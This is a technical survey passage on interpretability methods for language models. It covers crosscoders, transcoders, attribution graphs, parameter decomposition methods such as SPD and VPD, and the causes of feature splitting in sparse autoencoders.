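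In an acausal crosscoder, a latent's activation can depend on layers later than the ones it reconstructs. This is acceptable for finding out which features exist, but the network can't compute them that way. Causal crosscoders are better suited to tracing circuits. If a latent that reads at layer 10 depends on a feature first read at layer 1, a researcher can connect the two directly without following a copy through every layer between.

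### Results from an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at every layer of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. Since sharing a latent between layers does not reduce the crosscoder's penalty, the improvement suggests that the layers contain a lot of duplicated structure. One shared latent can replace several single-layer latents, which leaves the others free to represent features that would otherwise be missing.

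Crosscoders need fewer latents than SAEs but more compute to train. Each crosscoder latent has encoder and decoder weights for all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder takes about 18 times as much compute as training SAEs with the same total number of latents. When each method was used at its best width, the crosscoder needed about twice the training compute of the SAEs to reach the same loss at large compute budgets.

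The crosscoder did far better than separate SAEs when Lindsey and colleagues compared total error at a given number of active latents across the whole model. This measure favours the crosscoder almost by definition, because a latent that helps to rebuild 18 layers counts once, while copies of it in 18 SAEs count 18 times. But having fewer latents to track is also what matters to someone trying to follow a computation. Lindsey and colleagues say researchers could in theory merge the copies after training by grouping SAE latents that are active on the same inputs. They expect this to be difficult in practice because separate training runs produce different latents.

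To see how far features extend across layers, they plotted the length of the decoder vector in each layer for 50 randomly chosen latents. Most peaked in one layer and declined on either side. The decline was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many latents had substantial decoder vectors in most or all layers. When each latent could cover only a window of neighbouring layers, the loss fell steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no window size stood out as a natural choice for a smaller crosscoder.

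The latents' directions were more similar across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even between layers where the decoder vectors were long. If the residual stream only carried features along, their directions would stay fixed. A second experiment suggests that MLPs cause some of the drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained latents that read the residual stream before an MLP and reconstructed both that activation and the MLP's output. Some latents were present only before the MLP, some only in its output, and some in both. For the shared latents, the directions before and after were only weakly related, so the MLP appears to preserve the meaning of many features but change their direction.

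The latents found only in the output give some indication of what an MLP computes. One was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents for individual words of this kind in particular contexts.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found a similar drift during training. They trained crosscoders on one layer of each of two Pythia models, using 32 training checkpoints in place of different layers. They measured how strongly a feature was present by its decoder length and checked this measure against linear probes. Around training step 1,000, most features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. A method that required fixed directions would have counted many of these as new features.

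None of this establishes that layers compute a feature jointly. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that decoder length would also rise gradually if one layer produced a feature in full and the next amplified it. They conclude that distinguishing the two cases would require circuit analysis.

Lindsey and colleagues had already begun to adapt crosscoders for that purpose. Their weakly causal crosscoders fell between SAEs and acausal crosscoders in training compute. But they used latents three to four times less efficiently than acausal ones, probably because each latent could use information from only one layer. Lindsey and colleagues considered this acceptable in return for simpler circuits. They also tried a strictly causal version that predicts MLP outputs, and Anthropic's later work built on it.

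### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the network computes later activations from them. If one SAE covers the input of an MLP and another covers its output, the effect of an input latent on an output latent depends on the rest of the input. For example, an MLP neuron might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ from two features that are each 0 or 1. Removing feature $a$ lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0 if $b$ is present and has no effect if $b$ is absent, so $a$ has no fixed effect on the output latents through this neuron.

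A transcoder avoids this by taking the place of the MLP. It looks like an SAE, but training makes it predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding the input. Each latent adds up its inputs and then applies its own threshold, so the nonlinear step now happens inside the latent and the connections between latents are linear. As Shi and colleagues set out, the direct contribution of latent $i$ to the input of an active latent $j$ in a later layer is

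$$f_i \times (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)$$

The activation $f_i$ depends on the text. The second factor, the overlap between latent $i$'s decoder direction and latent $j$'s encoder direction, depends only on the transcoder weights, so it is the same for every input. If the overlap is 0.5 and latent $i$ has activation 3, it contributes 1.5 to latent $j$, and doubling the activation to 6 doubles the contribution to 3.

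The formula doesn't predict whether latent $j$ will pass its threshold, and it treats the movement of information between tokens as given. It also describes the transcoder, so it applies to the network only as far as the transcoder is a good substitute for the MLP. Evidence on how good a substitute it is conflicts. Shi and colleagues report that Dunefsky and colleagues, who developed the method for tracing circuits, found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Google DeepMind found them worse than SAEs trained on MLP outputs at all six layers it compared in Gemma-2-2B. Differences in how well each team tuned the two methods could explain the disagreement.

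### Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

Transcoders trained one layer at a time still duplicate features that several layers write. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore combined the transcoder with the strictly causal crosscoder. Each latent in their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $\mathbf{f}^{k}$ lists the activations of the latents that read at layer $k$, the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

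$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} \mathbf{D}^{k \to \ell}\, \mathbf{f}^{k}$$

where $\mathbf{D}^{k \to \ell}$ holds the decoder vectors from layer $k$ to layer $\ell$. In the 13-latent example, one latent could read features 1 and 2 and write feature 3 to the outputs of both MLPs that build it.

Training minimises the squared error summed over layers, plus a penalty for each latent of

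$$\lambda \tanh\big(c\, \|\mathbf{d}_i\|\, f_i\big)$$

Here $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ is the norm of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors, and $c$ is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active latent incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$ whether it writes to one layer or ten, while ten strongly active single-layer latents would incur about $10\lambda$. So unlike the earlier crosscoder penalty, this one encourages merging latents across layers, whether or not the layers compute the feature jointly.

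Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest dictionary for the research model had about 88 active latents per token, and the largest for Haiku had about 235. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, since it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. But the result also shows how much is lost when small errors accumulate over layers.

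To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model whose activations and output exactly match the original model's on that prompt. They add each layer's reconstruction error back as a fixed, unexplained term called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and the factors by which the network rescales activations between layers. These changes guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output by the same steps.

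### Attribution graphs

With attention and rescaling frozen, the thresholds of the latents are the only nonlinear steps left. Ameisen and colleagues can therefore draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node directly contributes to another. For a latent $s$ that affects a later latent $t$ at the same token, the contribution through the residual stream is

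$$f_s \Big(\sum_{\ell} \mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot \mathbf{w}_t$$

The sum covers every layer that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads. Contributions through the frozen attention heads add up in the same way, and all the arrows into a latent sum to its input.

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explanation. The researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand.

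For example, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59. In the graph, some paths estimate the sum at different levels of precision, while another computes its last digit using a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The paths combine to give 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for the final 6. Haiku then confidently output 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the latents for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so the account is only roughly right.

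It would be more useful to read such circuits from the fixed overlaps between latents, without choosing a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition by looking only at latents that are active on sums. But across all latents, many of the largest overlaps connect pairs that are never active together, probably because of interference between the millions of latents that share the same residual stream. Most of their findings therefore apply to one prompt at a time.

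### The comparison with per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues used three measures to compare cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones trained separately on each layer of the 18-layer model. Each set had 10 million latents in total. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error node. Path length is the average number of steps from the input tokens to the output.

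Ameisen and colleagues found that switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores the most across their test prompts and shortened the paths. The table gives single examples, not averages over those prompts. Both scores are for a sentence that ends in "telephone", and the path lengths are for an analogy between capital cities.

| Measure | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
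|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Shorter paths may account for part of the gain in the replacement score, because each extra step can introduce unexplained error. Ameisen and colleagues note that one missing latent can stop a researcher from tracing a long chain further back. How useful the shorter paths are depends on whether the steps they omit were redundant copies or real parts of the computation.

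Some of them are probably there because the network amplifies its features repeatedly. In many models, including this one, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. Since each layer rescales its input to a standard size, an old feature becomes fainter unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new latent for each rewrite, while a cross-layer transcoder can cover them all with one. For a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer graph replaced the chain with latents at layer 1.

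The two sets had the same number of latents, but the cross-layer set had more parameters. Each cross-layer latent needs a decoder vector for every later layer, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the depth. By Barez and colleagues' formula, a cross-layer transcoder has about five times as many parameters as per-layer ones for an 18-layer model and about 21 times as many for an 80-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, the cross-layer version was better on some measures and about as good on others. They estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents on the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

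### Limits that the researchers concede

The most obvious gap is attention. A graph shows what information moves from one token to another but not why the network moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that an attention head picked out the word that had followed "Aunt" before. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows the letter B leading to the answer B, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

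A second concern is that the replacement may produce the right activations through different computations from the original network's. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two kinds of latent reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original network does work this way, the simpler cross-layer graph misdescribes it.

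They tested for such differences by changing latents and measuring the effects later in the network. On 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. This is encouraging, but their method of intervention almost guarantees that the direct effects match, so only the effects further along are a real test. When they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the results one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then accumulated from layer to layer, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar results, so the test gives no clear reason to think either kind is more faithful.

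Spanning layers also doesn't prevent feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no latent that was active on all twelve, and latents became more specific as the dictionary grew. Grouping latents by hand made up for this in their case studies, but it takes a lot of work, and the same group may contain different latents on another prompt.

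### Current use

In May 2025 Anthropic released software for building attribution graphs on open models and a website for exploring them (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library, available on PyPI as *circuit-tracer*, accepts both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, so researchers can use the graphs without accepting that features span layers.

Researchers have been slow to adopt cross-layer transcoders. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues name only a few applications, including a study of how a model handles "greater than" and one of how models represent several languages. They attribute the slow adoption to the difficulty of training the transcoders at scale and of using the resulting circuits in practice. They also caution that the 50% match came from a small model and short texts, and list fidelity in large models as an open question.

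Some researchers are trying to simplify the attention that the graphs leave out. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model so that each attention head draws on only a few tokens. The model performed almost as well as before, and its attribution graphs had fewer attention paths between latents.

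## The view that the computation should be decomposed instead of the activations

An attribution graph traces a computation from input to output, but its latents belong to a replacement model, not the network. The most radical of the four views is that researchers should instead decompose the trained weights, because the computation is carried out by the weights and the nonlinear steps between them. This decomposition produces parameter components, which are vectors with one entry for every weight in the network. The components sum to the trained weights.

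### Why activations may be the wrong object

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, argue that activations are only the results of a network's mechanisms, so a dictionary of activations can't explain why they are arranged as they are. In their example, an "Einstein" latent has a direction close to those of latents for physics, Germany and famous people, but a dictionary treats these latents as independent units. They suggest that the Einstein direction is close to the physics direction because the network applies its physics mechanisms to whatever lies along that direction. This is still a conjecture, since they tested their method only on toy networks.

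Another complaint is that connections between features are hard to measure. The usual measure is the overlap between the direction that one feature writes and the direction that a later unit reads. In superposition, this number mixes real connections with accidental overlaps. In the earlier example, three features lie in a plane with directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). A neuron in the next layer that should respond only to feature 2 might have weights (−0.6, 0.8). Its connection to feature 2 is then 1, but it also has connections of −0.6 to feature 1 and −0.28 to feature 3, which serve no purpose. Olah and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) call these unwanted connections interference weights. They can't be identified by their size, which is probably why researchers mostly have to trace circuits between latents one prompt at a time.

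Braun and colleagues add that sparse latents need not have sparse connections. If a layer only applies a linear map, its matrix is already a short description of what it does. A transcoder for that layer can still add narrower and narrower latents, and each new latent adds connections that need explaining.

### Linear transforms in place of latents

A more moderate response still imitates the network's layers but makes each unit more capable. A transcoder latent always writes in the same direction, and its activation sets only the length. The latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" shows the cost of this. Covering every pair of last digits in the same way takes 100 latents, or 55 if the order of the numbers doesn't matter. In Anthropic's sparse mixtures of linear transforms (2025), each unit applies a small matrix to the input:

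$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_t g_t(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{M}_t\, \mathbf{x}$$

The gate $g_t$, like a latent's activation, is zero on most inputs. The matrix $\mathbf{M}_t$ has low rank, so it reads from and writes to only a few directions.

Suppose a network represents last digits as points on a circle, 36 degrees apart. Adding 9 then rotates the circle by 324 degrees, whatever the other digit is. For example, it moves 6 from 216 degrees to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180 degrees, the position of 5. Ten rotations, each gated on a different last digit of the second number, could replace all 100 latents, but only if the network actually uses a circle.

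*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) groups these mixtures with transcoders, because both fit simple functions of a different form from the network's own. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues object that researchers can't easily relate these functions to the network's weights, which makes it hard to plan a precise edit or predict how the network will behave on other data.

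### Splitting a matrix by use

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network doesn't need all of its mechanisms on every input. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps using neurons in several layers. They argue that a single vector in weight space implements this fact. Removing that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact and not otherwise.

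On this view, a network's components must sum to its trained weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be simple, involving few layers and few directions per layer. A neuron-by-neuron description sums to the weights, but it is needlessly long and its units are polysemantic.

A small matrix shows what the method looks for:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

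Parts $A$ and $B$ have rank one, so each reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. Suppose the network only receives multiples of (1, 0) and (1, 1). On (1, 0), part $A$ returns (2, 1) and part $B$ returns zero. On (1, 1), part $A$ returns zero and part $B$ returns (1, 3). So on every input, one part produces the entire output, and a researcher can remove some or all of the other part without changing the output.

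The weights alone don't determine this split. Dividing the matrix into its two columns also gives two rank-one parts that sum to it, but the input (1, 1) then needs both parts. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, can't find $A$ and $B$ because it always uses perpendicular reading directions, and (1, −1) and (0, 1) aren't perpendicular.

### Attribution-based decomposition

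The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains a set of components that are each as large as the network. For each input, APD runs the original network and uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network again, using the sum of the $k$ components with the largest estimated effects as its weights, and trains the components to reproduce the original output. Other losses push the sum of all components towards the original network's weights and penalise components of high rank.

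Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. In one, five features pass through a two-dimensional layer, and each column of the weight matrix matters only when its feature is present. APD found a component for each of the five columns, whereas singular value decomposition could have found at most two components. The average cosine similarity between APD's components and the true columns was 0.998, but the components were only 89% as long.

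Another toy network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each function turns an input $x$ into $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and each neuron contributes to several functions. APD again found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the components, the output changed only slightly if they kept the ones for the active inputs, but a lot if they removed those too. Some components also partly computed a second function.

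The cross-layer test split the 50 neurons equally between two successive MLPs. APD needed no change to learn components that used neurons in both, because a vector in weight space covers every layer. However, more components mixed two functions than in the single-layer test. APD also favours single layers, because it measures simplicity by adding up the ranks of each layer. A mechanism spread over two layers can therefore seem more complex than the same mechanism in one.

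APD is impractical for larger networks. In the worst case, its memory use grows with the square of the number of weights, and its results depend heavily on $k$, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Gradients also don't reliably predict what happens when a component is removed completely. *Local loss landscape decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) relies on gradients even more directly. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), it searches for sparsely active directions in weight space that reconstruct the gradient for each input, rather than the weights. These directions describe how the network responds to small changes, which may differ from how it responds when a mechanism is removed.

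### Random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), replaced the gradients with actual removals. SPD splits every weight matrix into rank-one parts called subcomponents, like $A$ and $B$ above. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, each subcomponent can be stored as 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which allows mechanisms in superposition.

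In place of $k$, SPD learns a causal importance $g_c$ for each subcomponent on each input. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay, and a value of 0 means that removing any fraction of it should leave the output unchanged. Small neural networks predict these values. During training, SPD replaces each weight matrix with a masked version:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

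Here $\mathbf{v}_c$ is the direction that the subcomponent reads, $\mathbf{u}_c$ is the direction it writes, and $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The loss penalises high importances and changes in the network's output, and it pushes the subcomponents to sum to the original weights.

In the small example, the correct importances for the input (1, 0) are 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$. With these importances, the output is (2, 1) whatever the random numbers are. If the predicted importance of $A$ fell to 0.5, its mask could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and the output could shrink to (1, 0.5).

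Random masks also rule out some false decompositions that have the right sum. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional input. The correct decomposition has two rank-one parts, and most inputs need both. A false one could use four parts, each of which reads and writes a single direction, at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees. For an input along any of those directions, one part alone gives the right output, so the false decomposition looks sparser. The four parts add up to twice the original matrix, but a fifth part that subtracts the original matrix would correct the sum. The method could label that fifth part unimportant on every input. A random mask that keeps the first four parts and drops the fifth would then double the output, which the loss would penalize.

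SPD did better than APD on the toy networks. On the five-feature network, it recovered the directions perfectly and the lengths to within 1%. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted a layer that copies its two-dimensional input. APD failed on this network, while SPD, with 20 subcomponents available for each matrix, used only seven in total, five for the features and two for the copying layer.

SPD and APD gave different results on the network with 100 functions. Both found one part per function in the weights into the neurons. In the weights out of them, APD had found about one part per function, but SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all needed together, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think APD was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. They admit they hadn't been sure of the correct answer beforehand, so this toy network was a weaker test than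 it first appeared.

SPD also handled functions spread over two and three MLPs, though the results varied with the random initialization. But each subcomponent lies in a single matrix, so someone must group them into full components when a mechanism has rank above one or spans several layers. The researchers could do this by eye because they knew which functions the toy networks computed, and they left a general clustering method to future work.

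### Adversarial masks

Random masks rarely remove the most damaging combination of subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without an adversary, they could find masks that made the network's output worse than random while removing only supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Their newer method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore trains the decomposition to withstand both random masks and the most harmful masks that an optimiser can find within the limits set by the importances.

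The stricter test is meant to ensure that explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the whole network. Without it, one could invent a separate component for every training text, reproduce every output perfectly and learn nothing about the network. If including unimportant components does no harm, the components needed for one text can be combined with those needed for another, and the larger set will still work on both.

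VPD also adds a penalty, absent from SPD, that encourages simple subcomponents. A rank-one subcomponent can contain two unrelated mechanisms, for example one that operates when the scalar it reads from its input is positive and another when it is negative. The new penalty is larger for one subcomponent that matters on half of all tokens than for two that each matter on a quarter, so training favors separating the mechanisms.

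### Results from a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 of these were live, meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. On average, 205 subcomponents were needed for each token.

The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

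| Weights used | Prediction loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents that VPD marks as important behave like a version of the model that was trained much less. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a figure of 10% for GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent SAE in a single layer. VPD's result is more impressive because it replaced every layer at once, but the researchers caution that the two models may not have used their training compute equally well.

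The decomposition is much less reliable when the masks are chosen adversarially. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far the masked model's predicted probabilities were from the original model's. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave every token the same probability would score at most about 10.8. Masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore still ruins the model's predictions.

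Complete robustness may be an unreasonable requirement because of interference. Suppose 1,000 inactive mechanisms each add a stray 0.01 or −0.01 to some output. The total is usually only about 0.3 in either direction. An adversary that removes all the negative contributions leaves a total of about 5, even though the network doesn't use any of these mechanisms on that input. To limit such attacks, the adversary in the evaluation must choose one set of masks for a whole batch of texts. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a better decomposition could be far more robust than theirs, but they still don't know how much robustness is enough. Until this is known, it is uncertain whether explanations of separate inputs can be combined as they hope.

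The size of the dictionary had little effect on VPD. With half, one, two and four times the main number of subcomponents, the number that activated at least once in a million tokens stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction quality stayed about the same. (This count is lower than 9,972 because it uses a different threshold.) By contrast, transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their latents at widths of both 4,000 and 32,000.

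The accuracy comparison with transcoders is less one-sided. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs, the model predicted text better with VPD than with transcoders at a given sparsity, whether they counted active units or active parameters. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas these transcoders had trained on each layer's output. With matched training objectives, VPD was no longer generally better, although it outperformed the transcoders when tested on an objective different from the one used in training.

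To measure interpretability, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once they ignored importances below 0.1. They justify this cutoff by noting that it barely changes the model's performance.

### Attention, circuits and edits

VPD treats attention weights in the same way as MLP weights, which helps with the main gap in attribution graphs. An attention head decides how much one token draws on another by computing a score from a query matrix and a key matrix. With both matrices decomposed, and leaving out the encoding of word order, the score between tokens with activations $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ becomes

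$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{v}_c)\,(\mathbf{u}_c \cdot \mathbf{u}_{c'})\,(\mathbf{v}_{c'} \cdot \mathbf{y})$$

where $c$ runs over the query subcomponents and $c'$ over the key subcomponents. Each term is the contribution of one pair, so a researcher can see which pair made the head look at a particular token. One pair, for example, joins a query for forms of "to be" with a key for "it", and so detects phrases such as "it is".

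Another pair makes tokens attend to the ones just before them. Researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single "previous token head", but this pair had substantial weight in several heads. Removing its contribution on sample prompts destroyed attention to recent tokens in all the heads where that attention had been moderate or strong. This result is better evidence that several heads share the behaviour than the spread of weights is, because subcomponents in attention layers span all the heads by default.

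A study of how a model closes brackets shows how much larger an explanation becomes under a stricter standard. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547, and removing two MLP subcomponents lowers this to 0.046. A graph of 14 subcomponents still predicts the bracket when all the others are off, but it fails completely when an adversary can turn others back on. For the shorter text "< u", a graph pruned against an adversary contains 162 subcomponents.

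Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They changed the direction written by a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", so that the model would predict the letter "o" and complete a surprised face. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method trained on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. The researchers describe the case as cherry-picked, since few tasks have subcomponents devoted to them so exclusively.

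### Scale and cost

No one has yet shown that VPD works on large models. Even for this small one, the auxiliary network that predicts causal importances has about 540 million weights, judging from the published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model has. The decomposition also trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. Applying VPD to another model usually requires retuning several settings. Bushnaq and colleagues added a clustering method, but they rarely used it, and it can't detect mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens.

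Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on single matrices from larger models, with poor results. In a similar odd-one-out test on Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 20% of the time for VPD's components, which is no better than chance, and 62% of the time for their own method's. They think VPD struggles because it trains a matrix deep inside the model partly through changes in the final output. VPD improved when they added a loss at the matrix's own output, which supports this explanation. But they were testing a competitor to their own method, and VPD's sensitivity to its settings may have lowered its scores.

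Cao, Pruinelli and Thai train an SAE and a set of rank-one weight parts together. Each latent turns one part on or off, and the active parts must reproduce the matrix's output. The method worked on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times as large as the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. But it omits VPD's losses on the weights and on ablations, so nothing directly ensures that the parts sum to the original matrix or that the inactive parts have little effect on the output. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai note that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Much of the gain in scale therefore comes from moving back towards activation dictionaries, and splitting or absorption in the SAE could carry over to the weight parts it controls.

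Another option is to train models that need no decomposition. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero, and reports that single weights can be interpreted directly, unlike in ordinary dense models. This approach does not help interpret dense models that have already been trained.

### Whether mechanisms add in weight space

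Parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions about activations than an SAE. A component can act on a single direction or a plane, or span several layers, and any combination of components gives weights that fit the original architecture. But the method assumes that a network's mechanisms add up in weight space, and that subtracting a mechanism's vector is the right way to remove it. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

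Redundancy makes this harder to accept. Suppose that either of two subcomponents is enough to make an attention head put nearly all its weight on one token. Removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both does. VPD can meet its conditions by marking one as important and the other as removable, and its loss doesn't favor either choice. The resulting account would describe the output accurately but omit that the network has a backup.

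The subcomponents also interact at the neurons, where their effects don't simply add. VPD's attribution graphs estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but they aren't enough to compute the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Their early look at MLP neurons suggests that these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, but they consider this evidence far from definitive.

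## Whether splitting comes from the model or from the training objective

The four views first disagree about feature splitting, because each explains it in a way that fits the remedy it proposes. Splitting has three possible causes. The network may have finer features that only a wide dictionary has room for. Dictionary training may split one feature into pieces because the pieces give a lower loss. Or the network may use a subspace that many sets of directions describe equally well, so that each training run settles on one set more or less by chance.

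If splitting occurs because wide dictionaries uncover finer features, the new latents should carry information that narrow dictionaries lack, and the network should process them differently. If the loss causes splitting, it should also occur in data that contain no finer features, and swapping one of the split latents for another should barely change the network's output. If training picks one of several equally good bases, individual latents should change from run to run while the subspace they span stays the same. All three explanations could be true, each for different latents in the same dictionary.

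### Splitting where there is nothing finer to find

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, generated artificial 100-dimensional activations with exactly two underlying features. A coin flip picks one of two centres, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ or $-\boldsymbol{\mu}$, each at distance 2 from zero, and every dimension then receives random noise of variance 1. The ideal dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre. An SAE with only two latents learned this solution when the L1 weight $\lambda$ was between about 1 and 3.

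They compared the best two-latent dictionary of this kind with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents. They drew the untrained dictionary's encoder directions at random from the same two clouds of points, reused them for the decoder, and tuned only their overall scale. This random dictionary had the lower total loss at every $\lambda$ up to about 7, beyond which the two-latent dictionary hardly ever activates. More training data couldn't reverse this, because the random dictionary doesn't depend on any particular training sample. The wide SAEs they trained on these activations also used many latents.

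How far this result applies to language models depends on what the extra latents do. The squared length of an activation averages 104, of which the two centres account for only 4 and noise for the rest, so the 1,000 latents probably do better mainly by reconstructing noise. That is still a fault, since a researcher would find 1,000 units in data that have two. But the leftover variance in a real network may contain real features, and a dictionary should then fit it.

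A second case comes from GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". To do so, it represents whether the correct name came first or second, a property with only two values. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from this task. According to Shi and colleagues, the SAEs split this property across at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme, and the sets hardly overlapped.

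For this task, Makelov and colleagues also built a dictionary by hand to compare with the SAEs, with one vector for each value of the property. They got each vector by averaging the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average. Replacing one vector with the other had the right effect on the model's answer more than 80% of the time. The SAEs could switch the property too, but only by changing more latents. Since one pair of vectors is enough, representing the property in the model doesn't seem to require ten units. This is probably the best evidence of loss-driven splitting in a language model, though averaging over many prompts would also hide any finer distinctions among those prompts.

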